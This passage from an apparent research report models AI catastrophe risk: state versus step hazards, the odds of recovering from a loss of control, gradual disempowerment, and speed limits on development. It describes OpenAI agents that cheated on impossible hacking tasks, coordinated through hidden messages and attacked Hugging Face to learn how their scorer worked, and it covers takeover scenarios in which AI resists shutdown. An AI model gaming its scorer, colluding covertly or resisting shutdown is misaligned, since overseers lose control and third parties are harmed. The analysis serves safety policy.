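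The first three limits describe almost the same loss. With a discount rate of 3 percent, everything beyond 196 years makes up about 0.28 percent of the future's value, and a permanent hazard of 0.009 percent removes about 0.29 percent. The planner values the three limits alike, as in the earlier comparison of a one-time risk with a steady hazard, although only the immediate risk leaves any chance of indefinite survival.

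All these limits are low partly because the calibration puts people today at more than 99 percent of the highest possible utility. In Jones's example with a curvature of 2, the average American is at six sevenths of the maximum, so growth can add much more. The relationship between the limits is therefore more informative about AI than their exact values.

### Danger after the 18 months

To test the assumption that danger ends with the transition, Gan adds a hazard that continues afterwards. Step hazard stops because no stronger model follows, but state hazard continues because the final model remains in use. This state hazard falls by 8.3 percent a month as researchers keep learning, so the total hazard stays finite.

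In the main scenario, the final model's state hazard at full speed is 0.6 a month. If that declined only at this rate, it would add about 7 to the cumulative hazard and make catastrophe almost certain. Gan instead scales all the hazards down so that the total risk, including the later danger, remains 75 percent. About five sixths of the hazard then comes after the transition, and the risk during the 18 months is only 21 percent. In a milder version, a quarter of the hazard comes after the transition.

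The table shows the total risk that remains under each rule. Every rule except the one without delay uses a year of delay.

| Rule | Danger ends with the transition | A quarter of the hazard comes later | Final model's state hazard continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16 percent | 15 percent | 11 percent |
| 12-month pause, with research computing moved to safety | 20 percent | 21 percent | 20 percent |
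| More safety research at customers' expense, no delay | 46 percent | 45 percent | 42 percent |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 65 percent | 55 percent | 23 percent |
| Only older models used for AI research | 68 percent | 63 percent | 45 percent |

The monthly ceiling improves most because it delays development near the end, and the knowledge gained during that delay protects people for as long as the final model is in use.

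For the same reason, a month's pause remains worthwhile until later in development. If a quarter of the hazard comes later, the latest point at which a pause is worthwhile moves only from month 15.9 to month 16.4. If the final model's state hazard continues in full, a pause at any point before completion lowers the total risk, because researchers can spend a month learning alongside a weaker model instead of a more dangerous one. Much of the disagreement about early and late pauses may therefore come from different beliefs about what happens after the transition.

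### If people can regain control

The other end state may also be less final than the models assume. Suppose a share r of losses of control can be reversed, and that each recovery returns the world to its previous condition. Only the irreversible losses then count towards the eventual risk, so the relevant hazard is (1 − r)λ. The chance of permanent catastrophe is

(1 − r)λ/((1 − r)λ + μ).

With λ at 2 percent and μ at 8 percent, a 50 percent chance of recovery lowers the eventual risk from 20 to 11 percent, the same as halving λ would. A 90 percent chance lowers it to 2.4 percent. Preparing to regain control can therefore be as valuable as preventing its loss, though people would still suffer the temporary disasters.

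The share r of losses of control that people reverse depends on how fast they regain control relative to how fast the loss becomes permanent. Suppose that after a loss of control, people regain it at a rate of 10 percent a year, while the loss becomes permanent at 30 percent a year. Then r is 25 percent and the eventual risk is 16 percent. Doubling the rate of recovery to 20 percent a year would raise r to 40 percent and lower the risk to 13 percent.

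The world may also be different after a recovery. Governments frightened by the failure could cooperate, which would raise μ, but the failure could also destroy the institutions that safety depends on, which would lower it. If μ were halved after the first recovery, the eventual risk in the example with a 50 percent chance of recovery would be 12 percent instead of 11 percent.

This adjustment does not apply to every published estimate. The AI Futures Project defines its 75 percent as the chance of "irreversible AI takeover", so the figure already leaves out any takeover that people could undo. Multiplying it by 1 − r would count recovery twice.

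### Which outcomes are irreversible

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes. The first is extinction. In the second, humans survive but permanently lose the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilization. The third is permanent disempowerment, in which people may remain alive and prosperous but lose all meaningful influence over the long-term future and any realistic way of regaining it.

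Extinction is the clearest case of an absorbing state but also the hardest to reach. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone, because people live in many places under different conditions and some could adapt. Anyone who argues that a catastrophe would cause extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Recovery doesn't require rebuilding today's institutions or technology, only enough capacity for a viable future.

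Disempowerment is harder to classify because it depends on what people will be able to do later. Sienicki and Sienicki treat delegating decisions to AI as an existential loss only if people have no realistic way to reverse it. People might reverse it by using a right to overrule the system, replacing the system, or revising the arrangement through their institutions.

Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible because AI capabilities grow much faster than human abilities. They also expect the AI to prevent anyone from switching it off or reprogramming it. If they are right, r is close to zero after a full takeover, and any chance of recovery comes before then. Even the end of AI control need not mean a recovery. In their scenario where the AI stops working, people would be in charge again but might be unable to feed themselves.

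### Gradual damage and accumulated probability

Some researchers expect AI to do permanent harm without any sudden takeover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the hypothesis of a decisive catastrophe with that of an accumulative one. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative catastrophe begins with many smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and loss of trust in institutions, which together weaken society until a modest shock causes a permanent collapse.

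This accumulated damage persists, so next year's hazard depends on what people have already been through. Accumulated probability has no such effect. Under a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, the risk over ten years is 9.5 percent, but a world that survives those years is in no worse condition than when it started, and its chance of catastrophe the next year is still 1 percent.

If the yearly hazard started at 0.1 percent and damage added 0.1 percentage points each year, the risk over 30 years would be 38 percent, compared with 3 percent without the damage. Growiec and Prettner place their rising hazard in Kasirzadeh's accumulative category. It captures part of the idea of accumulating damage, but it depends only on consumption, whereas real damage also depends on how well people repair it.

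When damage can be repaired, the pace of development can determine whether a catastrophe happens. For example, a society might have a reserve that absorbs 20 units of damage before it becomes fragile. If AI causes 3 units a year and institutions repair 2, the reserve runs out after 20 years. At twice the pace of development, AI causes 6 units a year, institutions still repair 2, and the reserve lasts only five years. At two thirds of the original pace, repair keeps up with the damage and the reserve never runs out. Slowing down by a third would therefore prevent this catastrophe, whereas under step risk with ζ = 1 it would leave the total risk unchanged.

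The example assumes that the damage comes from the speed of change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that depends more on how capable AI becomes. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need human labour and cooperation. Labour has received around 60 percent of US national income for over a century. If AI replaces most human labour, companies depend less on workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens.

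In the milder form of this process, called relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford basic needs because AI outcompetes them for land, energy and raw materials. Neither form requires an AI to seek power or disobey its developers, so a world that aligned every system with its developers' intentions could still have a residual hazard.

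Slower development would delay this process but would not stop it if competition eventually replaced human workers. The delay would help if people used it to secure their influence by other means. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be easy, because companies that gain from replacing people can use their growing wealth to change laws and public opinion. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and they consider the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible".

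Many oppressive systems have fallen, which gives some reason to doubt that last judgment. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those systems needed people to work and fight for them, which gave their subjects some power and limited how badly rulers could treat them. AI could remove that dependence, so past recoveries are weak evidence about r in a world that no longer needs human labour.

Gradual harm is not always permanent. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, study how repeated conversations with AI might narrow a person's views or weaken their judgment, even if no single answer is harmful. They note that a later response or intervention can correct an earlier mistake, but warn that these effects are hard to detect because tests usually examine individual answers and people's beliefs have many causes.

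In a model with an absorbing state, catastrophe begins when recovery becomes impossible, which may be long before the worst harm appears. If people lost the power to reverse their dependence on AI in year 10 but hardship began only in year 40, a pause in year 20 would come too late, even though the economy could still be growing and most people could be better off than before.

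## What evidence can say about the size and shape of the hazard

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so most of the probabilities in these models are judgments. They also refer to different events over different periods. Converting them into hazard rates shows how much of the disagreement is about timing.

### Where the numbers come from

The AI Futures Project's 75 percent is the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during an 18-month transition at full speed. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, whether the question set no date or asked about the next 100 years. The median rose to 10 percent when the question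 specified that people would lose control of AI, even though this narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one. Differences of a few percentage points may therefore come from the wording.

Two other figures cover dangers besides AI. The Stern Review (2006), a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, assumed an extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year from all causes to justify discounting the future slightly. The limit on natural extinction from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues is the only one of these figures that is based on a long record.

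| Source | Event and period | Cumulative hazard | Average hazard rate a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI takeover, 18 months | 1.39 | 92 percent |
| Samotsvety | AI takeover, 2022 to 2100 | 0.29 | 0.37 percent |
| Grace and colleagues, 5 percent median | Extinction or similar from AI, 100 years | 0.05 | 0.05 percent |
| Stern Review | Extinction from any cause, 100 years | 0.10 | 0.1 percent |
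| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Natural extinction, 100 years | Below 0.00012 | Below 0.00012 percent |

Samotsvety's average hazard rate is 250 times lower than the AI Futures Project's, but its cumulative hazard is only about five times lower. Most of the difference in the yearly rates comes from spreading the risk over 78 years instead of 18 months. Samotsvety's figure also allows for the possibility that dangerous AI doesn't arrive by 2100. If such AI had an 80 percent chance of arriving by then, the risk given its arrival would be 31 percent.

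Newer forecasts are mostly about when the transition will happen. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If the survey's 5 percent risk were concentrated in the next two years instead of spread over the next hundred, the average hazard rate would be 2.6 percent a year instead of 0.05 percent.

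Other recent evidence ranks the dangers without giving them probabilities. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The sample is small and may not be typical, because most of the 182 people the team invited were not interviewed, and the team found some of those it invited through their published work on this subject.

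### One total, two hazard paths

Even an accurate estimate of the total risk would not show whether delay is a good idea. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 25 percent, and a new generation of AI will arrive in 20 years. The risk could come entirely from today's systems, at 1.4 percent a year until the new generation arrives and ends the danger. Or today's systems could be harmless, and the whole 25 percent could be a one-time risk at the launch of the new generation. In that case, each further decade of preparation would cut the launch risk by a fifth.

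| New generation arrives in | Total risk if today's systems are the danger | Total risk if the launch is the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13 percent | 31 percent |
| 20 years | 25 percent | 25 percent |
| 30 years | 35 percent | 20 percent |

A ten-year delay adds 10 percentage points to the risk in the first world and removes 5 in the second.

Asking forecasters for the risk by several different dates may not help distinguish a one-time risk from an ongoing hazard, because they don't know when the launch will happen. If the launch carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe and is equally likely to happen at any time in the next 40 years, the cumulative risk is about 6 percent after 10 years, 12.5 percent after 20 and 25 percent after 40. A steady hazard of 0.7 percent a year gives almost the same figures. It would be more useful to ask forecasters how the total risk would change if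 development took ten years longer.

### Learning from survival

Years without a catastrophe are also evidence that the hazard is low. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 5 percent a year, which makes the expected hazard 2.5 percent. A world with the 5 percent hazard has a 37 percent chance of surviving 20 years, while a world with no hazard is certain to survive. After 20 safe years, the odds that the world is dangerous have therefore fallen from even to 0.37 to 1, or a probability of 27 percent.

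| Safe years so far | Probability that the hazard is 5 percent | Expected hazard a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 20 | 27 percent | 1.3 percent |
| 50 | 8 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 100 | 0.7 percent | 0.03 percent |

After 20 years without a catastrophe, the expected hazard has nearly halved, but the true hazard has not changed. If it is 5 percent, the twenty-first year is as dangerous as the first. A government would be mistaken to credit its safety policy for the lower estimate. This is also a dangerous way to learn, since the chance of a catastrophe during those 20 years was 32 percent.

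A planner who ignored this learning and used a constant annual hazard of 2.5 percent would calculate an 8 percent chance of surviving a century. Given the equal odds, the true chance is just over 50 percent. The average hazard is a good guide to the next year but exaggerates the danger over long periods.

Learning can produce the same falling curve as real improvements in safety, even if the true hazard never changes. Suppose a forecaster is certain that some constant hazard exists but not how large it is, and represents this uncertainty with an exponential distribution that averages 1 percent a year. After t safe years, the expected hazard is 1/(100 + t). This is the slowly falling hazard from the start of the report, which leaves no chance of surviving indefinitely.

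Suppose the launch of an AI system is equally likely to carry no risk or a one-time 50 percent risk of catastrophe, so the expected risk is 25 percent. If the launch succeeds, that danger is over, whichever risk was the true one. The success is also some evidence that similar launches are safer than expected. If the next system carries the same unknown risk, its expected risk is now 17 percent. If it is much more capable than the first, the earlier success may be little evidence about its risk.

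### Why a clean record is weak evidence

People who study their own past will never find their extinction in it. Imagine 1,000 worlds, half with no hazard and half with a constant hazard rate of 5 percent a year. After 20 years, all 500 safe worlds and about 184 of the dangerous ones remain. Survivors in all 684 worlds count zero catastrophes, so they cannot use the count to tell which kind of world they live in. Combining their survival with the initial even odds gives a 27 percent probability that their world is dangerous. Someone who started out 90 percent sure of the danger would still be 77 percent sure after the same 20 years.

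Philosophers disagree about whether people should update their beliefs because they have survived. One argument against updating is that nobody can observe their own extinction, so observers would find themselves alive under either hazard. One reply is that people who were alive 20 years ago could not be certain then that they would survive, so their survival is evidence. The argument against updating is stronger for dangers that preceded everyone now living.

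Other evidence can make estimates of the hazard less dependent on our own survival. The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years, and a natural hazard of 1 in 870,000 a year would have given it only a 10 percent chance of lasting that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their limits with extinction rates among other mammals, which don't depend on human survival. There is no comparable record of other civilisations that built advanced AI.

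Evidence from years without a catastrophe also accumulates too slowly to enforce the proposed limits. Ruling out a hazard of 1 percent a month with 95 percent confidence would take 300 months, or 25 years, without a catastrophe. In the 18-month transition that Gan models, only about a ninth of the cumulative hazard falls in the first year. Someone who initially considered that scenario and a world with no danger equally likely would still give the scenario a 46 percent probability after surviving the year.

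In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They recommend that one group write detailed accounts of possible disasters and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. US terrorism insurers already do something similar. In one official exercise, they were asked to estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

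An estimate built from scenarios could include dangers that have never happened, but the probabilities would still be judgments. The total could rise because the writers thought of more disasters, even if the world had not become more dangerous. The scenarios would also have to specify what triggers each disaster, because a risk that arises with each new model needs a different policy from one that arises with each month of use.

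### Telling state risk from step risk

Smaller incidents happen often enough to give some evidence about these triggers. If the danger is mainly state risk, incidents should keep occurring at a similar rate for as long as people use a given model. If it is mainly step risk, they should cluster around the training or first use of new models and then become rarer.

Suppose two companies have the same amount of use and the same monitoring. One introduces four models in a year and records 20 incidents, while the other introduces one and records 11. The three extra models account for nine extra incidents, so each new model adds about three, and the remaining eight at each company come from a year of ordinary use. This evidence is weak because, with such small numbers, chance alone would often produce a gap of five or six incidents between two identical companies.

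The pattern over time can also mislead. Incidents might become rarer after a release because of safety learning, as engineers fix faults, rather than because a step risk has ended. If incidents rise after a release and stay high, the new model probably has a higher state hazard. Companies may also watch new models more closely, which would create a cluster of recorded incidents even if the true rate were constant.

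To estimate ζ, which measures how strongly step hazard responds to speed, researchers would need to compare periods of fast and slow progress. If a company doubles its pace and the number of step incidents per unit of capability gained stays the same, ζ is about 1. If that number doubles, ζ is about 2. Applying the result to catastrophes also requires assuming that they respond to speed as minor incidents do.

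### What the 2026 incidents show

The best-documented incident is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

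OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used the store this way, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

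Some features of the attack resemble state risk. The agents ran for days, and the danger grew as more of them found the board. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase, over 90 percent quickly joined the attack. Because the agents recruited each other, their actions were not 700 independent incidents. Doubling the number of agents in use could therefore more than double the hazard, even if no stronger model appeared.

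Other features suggest step risk. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. But these shares are evidence of a difference between the models only if the research model made up much less than 95 percent of all the agents OpenAI was running. Otherwise they reflect which model the company was testing.

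The investigation could not settle the question, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on a narrow scope. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. To connect the behaviour to a training step, they would need to know how it arose in training. To say anything about catastrophe, they would need to know whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. All three topics were outside the agreed scope. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

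Incident counts will probably miss some cases. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies and governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Outsiders would then learn about many incidents only if the companies disclosed them.

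By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The cluster could come from a new model, heavier use or a closer search of those months' records. The 19 cases show that such failures happen, but we can't tell how often they happen per month of use or per new model without knowing how many agents of each model ran each month and how closely OpenAI monitored them.

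Minor failures can also be frequent while the risk of catastrophe remains low for now. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The attack on Hugging Face is therefore better evidence about how control can fail than about the size of the hazard. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

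### Faster progress at Anthropic

The speed of development is easier to measure than the danger. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team with access to internal data estimated how fast the company's models were improving. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with 80 percent of the acceleration tentatively attributed to AI assistance.

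The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

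If all AI development accelerated by the same amount and safety knowledge stayed fixed, the cumulative hazard from passing through each level of capability would change as follows.

| Pace compared with before | State risk per level | Step risk per level, ζ = 1 | Step risk per level, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 9 percent lower | Unchanged | 10 percent higher |
| 1.4 times | 29 percent lower | Unchanged | 40 percent higher |
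| 2 times | 50 percent lower | Unchanged | 100 percent higher |
| 2.9 times | 66 percent lower | Unchanged | 190 percent higher |

METR's finding therefore doesn't by itself show that total risk has risen or fallen. It does imply more danger per calendar year if step risk matters, and an earlier rise in state hazard if more capable models are more dangerous to use.

The effect on safety knowledge may be more important. In an earlier example, a system arriving in four years carried a 22 percent risk because people had time to learn how to halve its hazard. If development went twice as fast but safety knowledge still grew with calendar time, the system would arrive in two years with a 30 percent risk. If AI also made safety research twice as productive, the risk would stay at 22 percent. METR's estimate covers gains in capability, so we can't tell from it which case is closer to the truth.

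### A speed limit for an unknown danger

A regulator may have to set the pace before anyone knows how dangerous the technology is. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. People can learn which it is by scaling it up, which is irreversible, or by waiting for more evidence, which postpones any benefits. The company developing it may know more than the regulator, but it cares less about the harm to society or gains more from success.

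The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it controlled development itself and had only its own information. It caps development at that level and lets the company go more slowly if it wants to. The cap responds to new evidence, unlike the fixed wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed. Good news can raise the cap sooner and bad news can hold it in place, but it never falls, because scaling up is irreversible.

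Suppose the next increase in scale brings society a gain of 10 if the technology is beneficial and a loss of 30 if it is harmful. Society should proceed only if the probability of harm is below 25 percent. A company that gains the same 10 but bears only 5 of the loss would proceed at any probability up to 67 percent. If the regulator's estimate is 40 percent, the cap on scale stops the company. If a year of tests then lowers the estimate to 15 percent, the regulator raises the cap.

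The company's private information can then only make the outcome safer. If the company learns that the probability of harm is 80 percent, it stops even where the cap would allow it to continue. Society benefits because it has more to lose than the company. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy in their model gives society a better worst-case result than the adaptive limit, whatever the company knows and however strongly its interests favour taking risks. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is also the only policy that both provides this guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later.

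The worst-case guarantee can delay development even when going ahead would benefit society. For example, if the company privately learns that the probability of harm is only 5 percent, the cap still holds until the regulator sees convincing evidence. To find the right cap, the regulator also needs an initial estimate of the danger and some idea of how quickly it will learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

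The result still holds if people can make a harmful technology safe over time, as long as this does not get easier at larger scales. Waiting then provides both information and protection. But the model assumes that scaling up a harmful technology always makes it more harmful, which excludes the case where the present level is dangerous and a more advanced one would end the danger. In that case, a speed limit could keep the world exposed for longer, as in any model of pure state risk.

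Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. The lack of harm is weak evidence about later systems, for the same reasons that any clean record is. What people learned from the stronger models supports their judgment better, and is consistent with Amodei's view that safety researchers could have done little with the models of 2023. The current version of the paper is from June 2026, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator using an adaptive limit would have to decide whether that attack should delay the next increase in the cap, and for how long.
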